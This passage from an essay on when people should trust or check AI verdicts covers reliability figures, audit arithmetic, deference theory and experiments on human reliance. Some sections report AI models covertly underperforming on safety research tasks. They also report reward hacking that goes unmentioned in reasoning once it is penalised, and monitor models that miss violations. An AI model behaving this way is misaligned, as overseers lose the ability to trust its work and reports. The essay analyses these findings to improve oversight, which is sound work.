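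The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 85.8% when a family of related questions counted as solved only if the model was consistently right across the different versions and repeated tries. All five reached 100% when one success in several tries was enough, so they had the ability but did not always use it. Kelly and colleagues point out that AI systems have meanwhile contributed to formally verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow.

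These figures do not estimate how often the models fail at ordinary work. The researchers built each family from a question that at least one of five earlier models had got wrong at least once in four tries, and they chose questions on which a failure would look absurd. The results do show that a model that answers a question correctly may still get a near copy of it wrong. Even the best models were inconsistent on about one family in seven.

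Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped far less with perception than with text and symbols. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a test of 2,876 visual questions that are easy for people, also found consistent weaknesses across tasks ranging from reading text in images to visual tracking. These results support treating vision as one fairly wide class in general-purpose models. An overseer who sees such a model miscount mugs has some reason to doubt its reading of a screenshot of the billing page, but much less reason to doubt its reading of the billing code.

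In other cases, subject matter is a poor way to separate reliable answers from unreliable ones. ZDNet Korea's *GPT-5도 이런 실수 한다고?* describes a Google Research study of 13 models, including the now dated GPT-5. GPT-5 answered 82.9% of questions correctly when they ran in one direction, such as where the band Oasis first performed, but only 74% when they ran in the other, such as which band first performed at the Boardwalk club. Both questions are about the same fact. When the researchers offered a choice of answers, the models did as well in the second direction as in the first.

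A model's reliability can also depend on how a task is presented. *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes an OpenAI test that used matched coding tasks. GPT-6 Astra met about 16% of the hidden grading criteria when OpenAI presented the work as AI capabilities research, and about 10% when it was presented as safety research. One OpenAI researcher suggested that the model treats the safety tasks as suspect without openly refusing them. Whatever the explanation, someone who had validated the model on "coding tasks" would have had no reason to class the two versions separately. Spot checks should therefore vary a question's wording and stated purpose as well as its topic.

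### What a confident tone is worth

Models also differ in what they do when they lack the right answer. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, measures this with a set of factual questions called AA-Omniscience. The firm takes the questions a model fails to answer correctly and counts the share on which the model gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining. Engadget's *Google's first Gemini 4 model is 'Argon'* reports that this share was 15% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, the lowest among leading models, and 54% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

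The difference strongly affects how reliable a definite answer is. Suppose two models can each answer 70 of 100 questions correctly and always do so without hedging. On the other 30, the model with the 15% rate gives four or five wrong answers, while the model with the 54% rate gives about 16. So 94% of the first model's definite answers are right, compared with 81% of the second's. If the questions are harder and each model can answer only 40 of them, the shares fall to 82% and 55%. The second model's definite answers are then wrong almost half the time, although they may read exactly like its definite answers to easy questions.

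The figures from *Humanity's First Exam* give another reason to put less weight on a confident tone, although Kelly and colleagues did not measure tone. If a model is right 97% of the time and sounds equally sure every time, its tone cannot help anyone find the other 3%. Consistency across near copies is only 86%, so the overseer also can't assume that a confident answer is right because the model was right, and just as confident, about a similar question. She would learn more by running the question several times. If the answer changes, she has an undercutting defeater that no single reply could have given her.

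### Why reasons for doubt stay hidden

A wrong verdict can come with an explanation in which every sentence is true. In a preliminary experiment for *Trusting the Tool*, a language model looked for security flaws in 30 pairs of functions, each with a vulnerable version and a repaired one. Its statements about particular pieces of code were almost always correct, and its errors were omissions and bad overall judgements. An overseer who checked such an explanation sentence by sentence would usually find nothing wrong. She would have to notice what it failed to mention, such as a missing limit on input length, and that takes much the same skill as reviewing the code without help.

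Training a model on people's approval can make the remaining errors harder to see. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) describes an early case in which a digital claw that was supposed to grab a ball hovered in front of it instead. This fooled a human observer, because hovering and grabbing looked the same from their angle.

Training could also make an overseer's own reading of written answers less informative. Suppose a model makes 100 kinds of error, all equally common. Raters notice 80 of them, and training removes exactly those. The model is now much more accurate, but an overseer with the same skills as the raters will miss all 20 kinds that remain. Before the training, finding nothing wrong with an answer was good evidence for it, because she would have noticed 80% of errors. Afterwards it is hardly evidence at all. She may still be right to accept the answer, but only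 because the model makes fewer errors, and she would need a better test than her own reading to learn that.

Training can also remove a warning sign without removing the fault behind it. Developers often look for such signs in a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before its answer. If a model asked to fix a bug writes that it will make the tests pass without fixing the bug, anyone who reads this has a defeater for the claim that the program now works. Researchers call this kind of shortcut reward hacking, because it earns the reward without doing the task.

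Google's safety report *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) describes a small training run, separate from any released model, in which a penalty for reward hacking also applied to the written reasoning. According to the results quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but signs of hacking in the solutions became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from the training process, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop.

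An overseer who counted suspicious words would have concluded that hacking had fallen by more than half. As a rough illustration of the error, if the run began with 100 hacks and their number grew by the same 26% as the suspicious features, about 11 of the 100 would have gone unmentioned at the start and about 46 of 126 at the end. Mentioned hacks would have fallen only from 89 to 80, while unmentioned ones quadrupled. One small run cannot establish how strong the effect would be in a released model, but it shows that a warning sign can become rarer while the fault becomes more common.

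In a passage quoted in thezvi's *Gemini 4 Argon*, Google says it avoids training directly against the systems that monitor its models' reasoning. But developers can do this by accident. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, Anthropic exposed the reasoning of Claude Mythos Preview to such pressure in about 8% of training episodes, in at least the second such incident at the company. Signs of misbehaviour may also be missing from a model's reasoning for other reasons. In most of the sessions in which OpenAI's researchers first noticed GPT-6 Astra working badly on safety tasks, its reasoning contained no obvious decision to do so, and OpenAI's monitors did not flag the behaviour as misalignment.

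Before an overseer is reassured by reasoning that shows no signs of a fault, she needs to know whether training has penalised those signs. If it has, or if nobody can tell her, she should rely on a test that checks for the fault directly, such as running the repaired program on inputs the model has not seen. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026) includes falsifiability among the properties that a trustworthy AI system must demonstrate. A code reviewer could come closer to this by replacing a bare "safe" with claims that someone could show to be false, such as "no request reaches this function without a login".

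### When a second model's agreement restores trust

If the overseer cannot find the faults herself, she might ask a second model. Suppose that 50 of the day's 1,000 changes are unsafe, and that each model wrongly passes five of them. If their mistakes are independent, the second model will on average catch 90% of the five that the first one missed, and only half an unsafe change will get past both. But if the models have similar weaknesses, the second might catch only two of those five and pass the other three. The second model catches 45 of the 50 unsafe changes in both cases, so the overseer needs to know how often it catches what the first one misses. She can measure this by planting faults in the code.

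Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) reports a warning from Britain's AI Security Institute that models of the same family may have similar blind spots. In a simulated security test, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra reviewed records of the earlier GPT-6 Astra's actions. It failed to flag 19% of the records that contained a violation, and 51% when it also received the earlier model's full chain of thought. OpenAI does not state how many records the comparison included or why the reviewer did worse, so the size of the difference is uncertain. But the test is a reason to worry that a second model may accept the first one's account of what it did.

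*Trusting the Tool* provides more evidence about this risk. The researchers gave language models some false notes about the functions they were auditing, though the notes came from a code-analysis program, not from another model. Some notes claimed that a missing safety check was present, while others claimed that an existing check was missing. Compared with true notes about the same operations, the false assurances lowered the detection rate for real vulnerabilities by up to 19 percentage points. The false alarms never significantly lowered accuracy, and often raised it, because the model looked for the check and found it.

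Telling models to be more sceptical did not reliably help. One model's accuracy under false assurances rose by 12 points when it checked each note against the code in a separate step and was then shown which notes had failed. The gain for another model was half as large and not statistically significant. If the results carry over to verdicts from other models, the overseer should give the second model the code but not the first model's reasons for calling it safe. Passing on the first model's warnings would be less risky.

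The second model's agreement must also address her doubt. If the doubt is about the length limit, a second run of the same model on the whole file is enough. But if she worries that this family of models overlooks a certain kind of flaw, she needs a reviewer that has found such flaws in tests.

When two models share weaknesses, the second is most useful where it disagrees with the first. In the example with similar weaknesses, the second model objects to two of the five unsafe changes that the first passed, and the overseer can find those two by reading the changes on which the verdicts differ. Both models pass the other three, so comparing verdicts doesn't help her find them.

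## When accepting by default costs less than checking

An overseer who has looked for reasons to doubt a verdict and found none still has to decide whether to check it. If she checks every verdict, she will spend most of her time on ones that were right, but accepting them all would let every error through. She can compare the two policies if she can roughly estimate how often the system is wrong, how often its errors come with a warning, how much harm an error does, and how long a check takes.

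### How much the absence of a warning proves

Suppose the system is right in a share *r* of its verdicts. A share *d* of its wrong verdicts show some warning sign, such as a failed test or an answer that changes on a second run, and a share *f* of its right verdicts show one too. Of all verdicts, *r*(1 − *f*) are right with no warning, and (1 − *r*)(1 − *d*) are wrong with no warning. When the overseer sees no warning, the probability that the verdict is right is therefore

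*p* = *r*(1 − *f*) / [*r*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *r*)(1 − *d*)]

Suppose the system is right 95% of the time (*r* = 0.95), and warnings appear on 20% of wrong verdicts and 5% of right ones. The probability *p* that a verdict without warnings is right is then about 0.958. Looking for warnings and finding none has raised the overseer's confidence by less than one percentage point, because 80% of wrong verdicts show no warning either. If warnings appeared on 90% of wrong verdicts, *p* would be 0.994. If they were equally common on right and wrong verdicts, *p* would equal *r*, and finding none would give her no reason to change her confidence.

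The value of *r* in the formula must come from somewhere other than the verdict itself, much as White argued about appearances, but an overseer can estimate it by checking a sample. She must first decide what counts as wrong. *One note in three* (2026) examined 565 notes by three AI products that write up medical consultations. The share of notes flagged as faulty went from 28% to 97% when only the review standard changed. A missing comment and a leaked invoice are both faults, but the overseer should count them separately because they cause such different losses.

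### The cost rule

A check costs *c*. It prevents a loss *L* if the verdict is wrong, which has probability 1 − *p*, and if the check catches the error, which has probability *k*. She should accept without checking when

(1 − *p*) × *L* × *k* < *c*

The statistician W. Edwards Deming published a similar rule for factories in 1986. As Baudin (2017) explains, Deming divided the cost of inspecting one piece by the cost of accepting a defective one. If the share of defective pieces is below that ratio, inspecting every piece costs more than it saves. Deming's rule is the special case in which an inspection catches every defect.

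Suppose 900 of a day's 1,000 changes are of familiar kinds, where the system is right 99% of the time, and the other 100 are in the newly adopted language, where it is right 59% of the time. It makes 50 errors, 41 of them on the unfamiliar changes. Warnings are as common as before. One check takes ten minutes of reading, which counts as 1 unit of loss. An error counts as 100 units, and checks catch every error.

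| | Familiar | Unfamiliar | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdicts | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Accuracy | 99% | 59% | 95% |
| Wrong verdicts | 9 | 41 | 50 |
| Wrong verdicts with no warning | 7.2 | 32.8 | 40 |
| Probability that a verdict with no warning is right | 0.992 | 0.631 | 0.958 |
| Expected loss from accepting it | 0.8 | 36.9 | 4.2 |

An overseer who knows only the pooled accuracy expects to lose 4.2 units on each verdict she accepts, so she should check everything, which uses 1,000 units. With the separate figures, she should accept familiar verdicts that show no warning and check the rest. She would then use about 146 units on checks and lose 720 to the seven or so errors that get through, a total of 866. If she accepted every verdict without a warning, familiar or not, the total would exceed 4,000.

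A real system's accuracy can vary this widely between tasks. *The Checking Problem* (2026), a study of AI tools for regulated firms, tested one openly available model that scored 92.7% across all workflows but only 31.9% on reconciliation, which involves finding discrepancies in financial statements. Two other models scored above 97% on reconciliation, so a firm couldn't have predicted the failure from the task alone.

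A single overseer can't do 146 checks in a day, since they would take 24 hours. If she has time for 40, she should check the verdicts most likely to be wrong, which are not always the ones with warnings. Verdicts on unfamiliar changes are wrong 37% of the time even without a warning, whereas verdicts on familiar changes are wrong only 4% of the time with one. Using all 40 checks on unfamiliar changes, starting with those that have warnings, would catch about 19 errors. A random 40 from the verdicts with warnings would catch seven, and a random 40 from the whole day's work would catch two.

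She can also choose how thoroughly to check. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) models verification as taking more effort the deeper it goes. Early checks find obvious errors, while later ones require steps such as recomputing a result or consulting an expert. Suppose a three-minute skim takes effort equivalent to a loss of 0.3 units and catches half the errors. On a familiar change with no warning, it prevents an expected loss of 0.42, so it is worth doing even though a full check isn't. Whether she should accept a verdict outright therefore depends on the useful check that takes the least effort.

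Whether the rule favours checking depends on how much of the loss the overseer bears. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes skimming a change as a cost-benefit decision by the reviewer, and notes that shallow review becomes rational when the consequences of a missed defect feel remote. If an error costs the company 100 units but the overseer feels only a tenth of that, then going by the pooled figure she would accept every verdict that carries no warning, and telling her to be careful would change neither the company's loss nor the share she feels.

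### What random audits can establish

The overseer can learn that the system is right 99% of the time on one group and 59% on the other by checking a random sample of verdicts in each, including those she would otherwise accept. If she audits 300 and finds no errors, she can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1%, because at a rate of 1% the chance of 300 clean results is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, a note for surgeons, recommends the general version of this calculation, which the statistician Hanley published in 1983. After *n* cases with no adverse event, the 95% upper limit on the event rate is roughly 3/*n*.

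The limit applies to the underlying error rate. Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen (2009) warn in *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions* against also treating three as a reasonable maximum for the number of events in a future sample. If the true error rate were 1%, the next 300 verdicts would contain more than three errors about 35% of the time.

If an error costs as much as 100 checks, default acceptance is better than checking only when the error rate is below 1%, so 300 clean audits are just enough to support accepting by default. In general, she needs about 3*L*/*c* clean audits. At *c* each, they cost about 3*L*, the same as three errors, whatever a single check costs. But the audits may not settle the question, because the familiar verdicts in the example have an error rate of 0.8% when they show no warning. In 300 audits she would usually find two or three errors, which would leave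 it unclear whether the true rate was below 1%.

Detecting bad performance takes far fewer audits than confirming good performance. If the system is wrong on 41% of unfamiliar changes, auditing ten at random will find at least one error more than 99% of the time. An overseer can therefore test a new kind of change with a small sample and save large samples for the kinds she hopes to stop checking.

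*The Verification Tax* (Wang, 2026) proves a related result about calibration, the match between a model's stated confidence and its accuracy. If an audit is too small for us to expect about one error in it, no method can detect miscalibration. At an error rate of 0.1%, that means checking at least 1,000 answers, so better models need larger audits. Wang also argues that without any checked answers, neither a model's own signals nor another model's opinion provides information about calibration. The proof covers the worst case. An overseer could still learn something from a second model whose accuracy she had already tested on similar changes.

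Larger audits also put more strain on the people doing them. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on governing AI output where errors have serious consequences, points out that human inspectors miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare, so in the cost rule *k* falls as *r* rises. If an auditor who catches only half the errors finds none in 300 verdicts, the true error rate could still be 2%.

### Why checking only flagged verdicts hides a decline

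Suppose a system update adds 45 errors a day on familiar changes, raising the error rate on these changes from 1% to 6%, and none of the added errors triggers a warning. An overseer who checks only verdicts with warnings would see about 44 a day instead of 46, and roughly 4% of them would be wrong, as before. Her records would look slightly better, but the cost of the errors she accepted would rise from 720 units a day to more than 5,000.

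She would notice if she also audited 50 familiar verdicts without warnings each day. Before the update, she would find three or more errors on fewer than 1% of days, and afterwards on about 60%. The audits take 50 units of effort a day, but even before the update they prevent about 42 units of loss by catching occasional errors, so the net burden is about 8 units.

*Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) audited 350 records labelled by the language model Qwen and estimated that 91% of the resulting bias in its statistics came from cases the model had missed, with an uncertainty range of 58% to 99%. It therefore directed the next round of audits at records the model had not flagged. When it added a rule based on location to the model's labels, misses accounted for only about half the bias, and the recommended audit covered both flagged and unflagged records. A team has to sample both groups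 at first to learn where its errors are.

*Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues, 2026) describes a procedure in which an expert reviews every decision whose confidence score is below a threshold, plus a random share of those above it. Each error the expert finds below the threshold lowers it slightly, while each error found in a random spot check raises it much more, because that error represents many others that nobody reviewed. With a 5% spot-check rate and a target of letting at most 10% of errors escape review, one spot-check error moves the threshold 170 times as far as an error below it.

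The share of errors that escape review then approaches the target even if the confidence scores are poor or the system changes over time. With random auditing alone, the expert would have to review 90% of all decisions to reach the same target. But the guarantee takes effect slowly when errors are rare. With a 5% spot-check rate and a typical step size of 0.05 for the threshold, the procedure needs 1,000 errors to come within four percentage points of the target, which takes 20 days at 50 errors a day. The guarantee also assumes that the expert is always right. The target covers all errors together, so those that escape could all be in the new programming language.

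### Deference as letting someone else decide

The cost rule treats a verdict as simply right or wrong. Many systems also report a probability, and philosophers have asked how a person's own probabilities should relate to an expert's. The traditional answer, called Reflection, is that she should adopt the expert's probabilities when she learns them. In *Deference Done Better*, Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021) object that this rules out deferring to a modest expert, one that isn't certain its own opinions are those worth following. Once she learns the expert's probabilities, she is certain that they are the ones worth following. A modest expert isn't certain of this, so she can't adopt all its probabilities.

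Under a weaker principle, New Reflection, the overseer should adopt the opinions the expert would have after learning that it was the expert. Dorst and colleagues show that this permits deference to a source that is reliably wrong. Suppose she knows that the system gives "safe" a probability of 20% whenever a change is safe and 80% whenever it isn't. Under New Reflection, she could still count as deferring to the system, even though it would make the wrong choice every time.

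Their own proposal, Value, is that a person defers to an expert when, for any decision, she would rather have it made with the expert's probabilities than with her own. They prove that Value is equivalent to Total Trust, which requires that, for any quantity *X* and threshold *t*, if she learns that the expert's estimate of *X* is at least *t*, her own estimate should be at least *t* as well. Both are equivalent to her expecting the expert's estimates to be at least as accurate as hers on every reasonable measure of accuracy. *A global accuracy characterisation of trust* (2023) extends this connection between trust and accuracy from single estimates to a score for all of an expert's estimates together.

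People usually defer on some questions and not others. For these cases, Dorst and colleagues give an example in which trusting an expert is justified even though the expert's probabilities are wrong. In a version about software, the system examines 100 changes, half of them safe. It gives 25 of them a 100% probability of being safe, and all are. It gives another 25 a probability of 0%, and none are. It gives the other 50 a probability of 60%, but only half of them are safe. An overseer who sees "60%" should therefore believe 50% rather than adopt the system's probability.

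She should still prefer its probabilities to her own for decisions about safety. Suppose releasing a safe change gains 45 units and releasing an unsafe one loses 55, so that a release is worthwhile only if the change is more than 55% likely to be safe. Without the system, she thinks each change is 50% likely to be safe and releases nothing. Using the system's probabilities, she would release 75 changes, 50 of them safe, and gain 875 units. But if she knows its record and corrects "60%" to 50%, she releases only the 25 changes it rates as certain to be safe and gains 1,125. A system can therefore deserve deference in this sense even when its user can improve on its probabilities.

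Like Zagzebski's test for authority, Value compares the expert's opinions with those the overseer already has, so it leaves out the time and effort a check takes. The theory also assumes that she has probabilities for how the system's opinions relate to the truth, which she lacks when the kind of change is unfamiliar.

### Measuring appropriate reliance

Researchers have often defined appropriate reliance on AI advice as accepting it when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* that this definition fails to separate how often a person follows the AI from how well she chooses when to follow it. They define reliance as the probability that she follows the AI's recommendation when it differs from her own judgement. The appropriate level is the one an ideal decision-maker would choose with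 the same information, without knowing the right answers.

In the earlier example, the overseer and the system disagreed on 230 changes. An overseer who overrides the system in the 30 cases where she has extra information makes 968 correct decisions in all. One who overrides it in 30 cases chosen at random makes about 930. Both have the same reliance, since they follow the system in 87% of disagreements. Guo and colleagues call the second overseer's shortfall discrimination loss, because she failed to tell which cases the system was more likely to get right. Reliance loss is the shortfall from following the system too often or too rarely overall.

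They applied this distinction to an experiment in which people answered law-school admission test questions with AI advice. Participants followed the AI more often than was ideal, but this worsened their results only slightly. Most of their loss came from accepting its advice on the wrong questions. The main analysis can exaggerate this discrimination loss because it compared participants with a decision-maker fitted to the experiment's own results, an unrealistically high standard. The researchers report that a more cautious benchmark supported their conclusions. If those conclusions hold, making participants more sceptical in general would have helped much less than showing them where the AI tended to fail.

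In a later paper, *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025) measure how much one party's information could add to another's. They compare the best result anyone could achieve from the AI's predictions alone with the best result from those predictions and the human's judgements together. The difference is the most that the human's judgements can contribute. A company can use this to test whether a proposed check is worth anything. If the overseer's reading adds no information to the system's verdicts, her check would have no value even if it were free.

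### What the calculation leaves out

The cost rule applies to one verdict at a time, but errors often cluster. A single fault might produce 72 wrong verdicts on one day in ten and none on the other nine. The average is still 7.2 a day, but 72 copies of the same security hole may do far more than 72 times the damage of one. Random audits are also less informative when errors cluster, because a clean sample from nine good days is weak evidence about the tenth.

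Models can also make the same mistakes, which lowers *d* when the overseer's warning sign is disagreement between them. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models failed a multiple-choice question, they picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of questions, but their majority vote was right on 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of three models had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among people. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that more accurate models tend to share more of their errors.

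A person and a machine can also rely on the same evidence. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) models someone who treats an AI's recommendation as independent of her own information when both rest partly on the same facts. Because she counts those facts twice, even informative advice can make her decisions worse. If the overlap is moderate, a weak system harms her and a stronger one helps. If the overlap is large, the best choice in the model switches from the human deciding alone to the AI deciding alone as the system improves, with no stage at which combining them is best.

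The figures in the rule also go out of date. Wang calculates when an audit expires by dividing the tolerated error in the estimate by the speed at which the system drifts. If the overseer can tolerate an error of one percentage point and accuracy drifts by a tenth of a point a week, the audit expires after ten weeks. The volume of work can change as well. *Flow-by-Flow* describes a review agency that halves its error rate while AI triples the number of applications. Harmful approvals rise by half, even though each decision is more reliable.

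The calculation works least well when losses are catastrophic. If an error costs as much as a million checks, acceptance requires an error rate below one in a million, and the overseer would need about three million clean audits to establish it. Even checking every verdict may not be enough. If checks miss one error in ten, a familiar change that shows no warning and passes a check still carries an expected loss of more than 800 units. The rule compares only accepting with checking, so it would lead her to check but doesn't account for the loss that remains. She could reduce *L* by releasing the change to a few customers first and keeping a way to reverse it. If the damage would be irreversible, she may have to refuse the release even though she has found nothing wrong with it.

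## Experiments on how people respond to right and wrong AI advice

The cost rule assumes that an overseer who sees a warning will act on it and has a fair chance of catching a wrong verdict when she checks. Researchers can test such assumptions by deliberately giving people right or wrong advice. The participants are mostly students and members of the public, and the tasks take only minutes. But because the researchers control the advice, they can compare people who received wrong advice with similar people who received right advice or none.

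### How often people adopt a wrong answer

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave 1,372 people seven questions with tempting wrong answers, in three experiments totalling 9,593 trials. In one question of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs ten cents, but the right answer is five. Most participants could consult a chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The researchers had secretly instructed it to give the right answer on some questions and the tempting wrong one on others, chosen at random, each with a short explanation.

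In the first experiment, people without the chatbot answered 45.8% of the questions correctly. Among people who had it, accuracy rose to 71.0% on questions where the chatbot was right and fell to 31.5% where it was wrong. These figures cover all questions, although people consulted the chatbot on only slightly more than half of them. When they did consult it, they gave its answer 93% of the time if it was right and 80% if it was wrong. Access to the chatbot also raised people's average confidence in their answers from 65% to 77%, even though about half of what it told them was false.

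Across the three experiments, when the chatbot was wrong, people who consulted it adopted its answer 73% of the time. They rejected its answer and answered correctly 20% of the time, and rejected it but still answered wrongly 7% of the time. Shaw and Nave call adopting AI answers with minimal scrutiny "cognitive surrender". They contrast it with using a tool while continuing to think, such as working out which sum to do and then using a calculator.

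The 73% figure overstates how often the chatbot misled people. Its wrong answers were ones that people tend to reach by themselves, so someone who gave the wrong answer after consulting it might have done so anyway. We can roughly estimate its effect in the first experiment. If the chatbot had no effect on the questions where people didn't consult it, the 14-point fall in accuracy over all questions means a fall of about 27 points on the 53% where they did. So out of 100 consultations with a wrong chatbot, about 80 ended with its answer, but only about 27 led people to miss a question they would have got right, and in most of the others they would probably have been wrong anyway.

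The second experiment gave some participants only 30 seconds per question. Without the chatbot, this lowered accuracy from 47% to 33%. With the same time limit, people who used the chatbot regularly answered 71% of questions correctly when it was right, but only 12% when it was wrong. A hurried overseer therefore has more to gain from a good system, but she catches few of a bad system's mistakes.

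### Why cadets seem much harder to mislead

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, report results that look very different. They asked 236 US Army cadets at West Point to judge from the wings and tail whether pictured aircraft were friendly or hostile. Each cadet answered within seconds, then saw a recommendation from an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst" and could keep or change the answer. The researchers compared the cadets with 702 people aged 25 or under who had attended university and had done the same task in an earlier survey of the general public in nine countries. On the easier aircraft, the cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of trials and the comparison group did so in 9.0%.

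Those percentages are much lower than 73% partly because they were calculated differently. Kahn and colleagues appear to have divided by all the easier trials with AI advice, and in about half of those the advice was right. When they analysed only trials with wrong advice, they estimated that 8.3% of cadets and 18.2% of the public would follow it. They also counted participants as following wrong advice only if they switched from a right answer to a wrong one. Shaw and Nave's 73%, by contrast, excludes everyone who did not consult the chatbot and includes people who would have been wrong without it.

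The results are much closer when measured as right answers lost per 100 trials in which the AI was wrong. The loss was about 14 in Shaw and Nave's first experiment, 18 for the public in the aircraft task and 8 for the cadets. The comparison is rough, because one study compared groups and the other counted changes of mind. Still, it gives no reason to think that the public was harder to mislead about aircraft than about bat-and-ball puzzles.

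Kahn and colleagues suggest that the cadets differed from the public because their training, including their education in AI, made them better judges of when to rely on it. The cadets were also much better at the task, which gave them good reason to keep their own answers. In practice rounds without time pressure, they identified 77% of the aircraft, while the public identified 52%, barely better than guessing. The difference between the groups remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, so skill may not be the whole explanation. But the public took the survey in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, and people were not randomly assigned to attend West Point, so the remaining difference may reflect something other than training.

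Incentives explain little of the contrast with Shaw and Nave's first experiment, because neither study paid people for being right. The cadets received a little course credit for finishing the survey. The order of events could matter more, since the cadets committed to an answer before they saw any advice, whereas Shaw and Nave's participants could open the chatbot before thinking about the question.

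Kahn and colleagues also report that algorithm aversion was much more common than automation bias, at 44.4% of trials for the cadets and 45.1% for the public. This is probably an artefact of how they counted. Only about half of the trials had right advice, so 45% of all trials would mean that people rejected right advice about 90% of the time, which is hard to believe. More likely, the count includes participants who already had the right answer and so had no reason to change it. The researchers say that their measure cannot fully distinguish distrust of the system from confidence in one's first answer.

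### Whether people stop trusting an assistant that is always wrong

Someone who learns that an assistant has been wrong four times out of four has a strong reason to stop treating its next answer as evidence. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people respond to such a record. Participants first answered 30 questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, each with two possible answers. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, usually a language model that the researchers had instructed to argue for a particular answer. The model was right in all of the first four conversations for some participants and wrong in all four for others. In the fifth conversation, it always disagreed with the participant.

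The third of their four experiments, with 420 participants, is the most informative. The researchers randomly chose which participants would learn the right answer after each conversation. The fifth conversation used the question that the participant had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average), so the model succeeded only if it talked the participant out of a right answer. Some participants had no conversation and saw only a one-line hint stating the model's answer.

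| Advice and feedback | Gave up a right answer after four right answers from the model | Gave up a right answer after four wrong answers from the model |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation, with feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Conversation, no feedback | 38% | 48% |
| One-line hint, with feedback | 25% | 6% |
| One-line hint, no feedback | 19% | 16% |

When people got feedback, they relied far less on the model that had always been wrong. Without feedback, the model's record made no significant difference to how much people relied on it, and the always-wrong model did slightly better in conversation.

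Feedback also had a drawback. Participants who knew that the model had been right four times were the most likely to give up their own right answer when it then made a mistake. By Raz's track-record argument, they had good reason to defer, because the model had corrected something they were confidently wrong about in two of the four earlier conversations. The result shows how a deserved reputation on one set of questions can mislead people about the next question, which is the danger that uneven reliability creates for an overseer.

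People also found it hard to stop relying completely on a model that gave bad advice. In the first experiment, participants were unsure about the fifth question, and 61% still adopted the model's answer after feedback had shown them that it was wrong four times. When there are only two possible answers, the best response to a source that is always wrong is to choose the opposite.

Participants without feedback detected some of the model's errors. In the first four conversations of the third experiment, when the model's answer differed from theirs, they changed their minds 81% of the time if the model was right and 48% if it was wrong. Yet doubting a wrong answer did not make them more cautious later. They seem to have found reasons to reject particular answers (Pollock's "rebutting defeaters") without inferring from them a reason to trust the model less (an "undercutting defeater").

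The fourth experiment compared GPT-5 with human advisers and gave everyone feedback. Across all conversations, GPT-5 persuaded people 83% of the time and the human advisers 65%. In the fifth conversation, GPT-5 persuaded people 90% of the time if it had been right in all four earlier ones and 55% if it had been right in only two. For human advisers the difference was small, 51% against 45%. Jones and colleagues also found that people relied heavily on the language model in the first conversation, before seeing any evidence about it, and relied on it less only after they learned of errors.

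This is close to what default trust recommends, since people accepted the model's answers at first and withdrew some of their trust when they received a defeater, a reason to doubt the model. But when no one told them the right answers, participants lacked defeaters and carried on as though the model had made no mistakes.

### What people say about an adviser and what they do

Companies that ask overseers whether they trust an AI system too much have reason to be careful with the answers. In the second experiment by Jones and colleagues, which gave no feedback, participants rated the always-wrong model as making more errors than the always-right one, but adopted each model's final answer about 90% of the time. Some participants apparently suspected that the always-wrong model was making mistakes but did not act on that suspicion.

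People can also rate advisers differently without behaving differently. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, asked people how much of a possible £97 lottery prize they would give to a malaria charity. Some discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another participant and some with nobody. Participants rated the chatbot as considerably more trustworthy than the human advisers, and its advice as more convincing, but the amounts they gave did not differ significantly. The chatbot and the human advisers suggested almost the same donation on average, so this doesn't show that people ignored the chatbot. It does show that a survey of trust is a poor substitute for counting which recommendations people follow.

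Kahn and colleagues told participants either that the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" on aircraft like these or that it was still in testing. Cadets changed their answers 8.5% of the time after advice from a source described as well tested and 4.6% of the time when it was described as still in testing. For young members of the public, the figures were 11.7% and 11.4%. Only the cadets, then, treated a lack of testing as a reason for doubt, as Lange's rule requires.

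### Errors on easy tasks and errors on hard ones

*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) tested the expectation that people lose more trust in a system when it fails at something simple. Each of 577 American adults watched a tool try to draw ten diagrams from written instructions and saw it fail on one, three or five of them. Half of the participants saw it fail on the simplest diagrams, and the other half saw it fail on the most complex.

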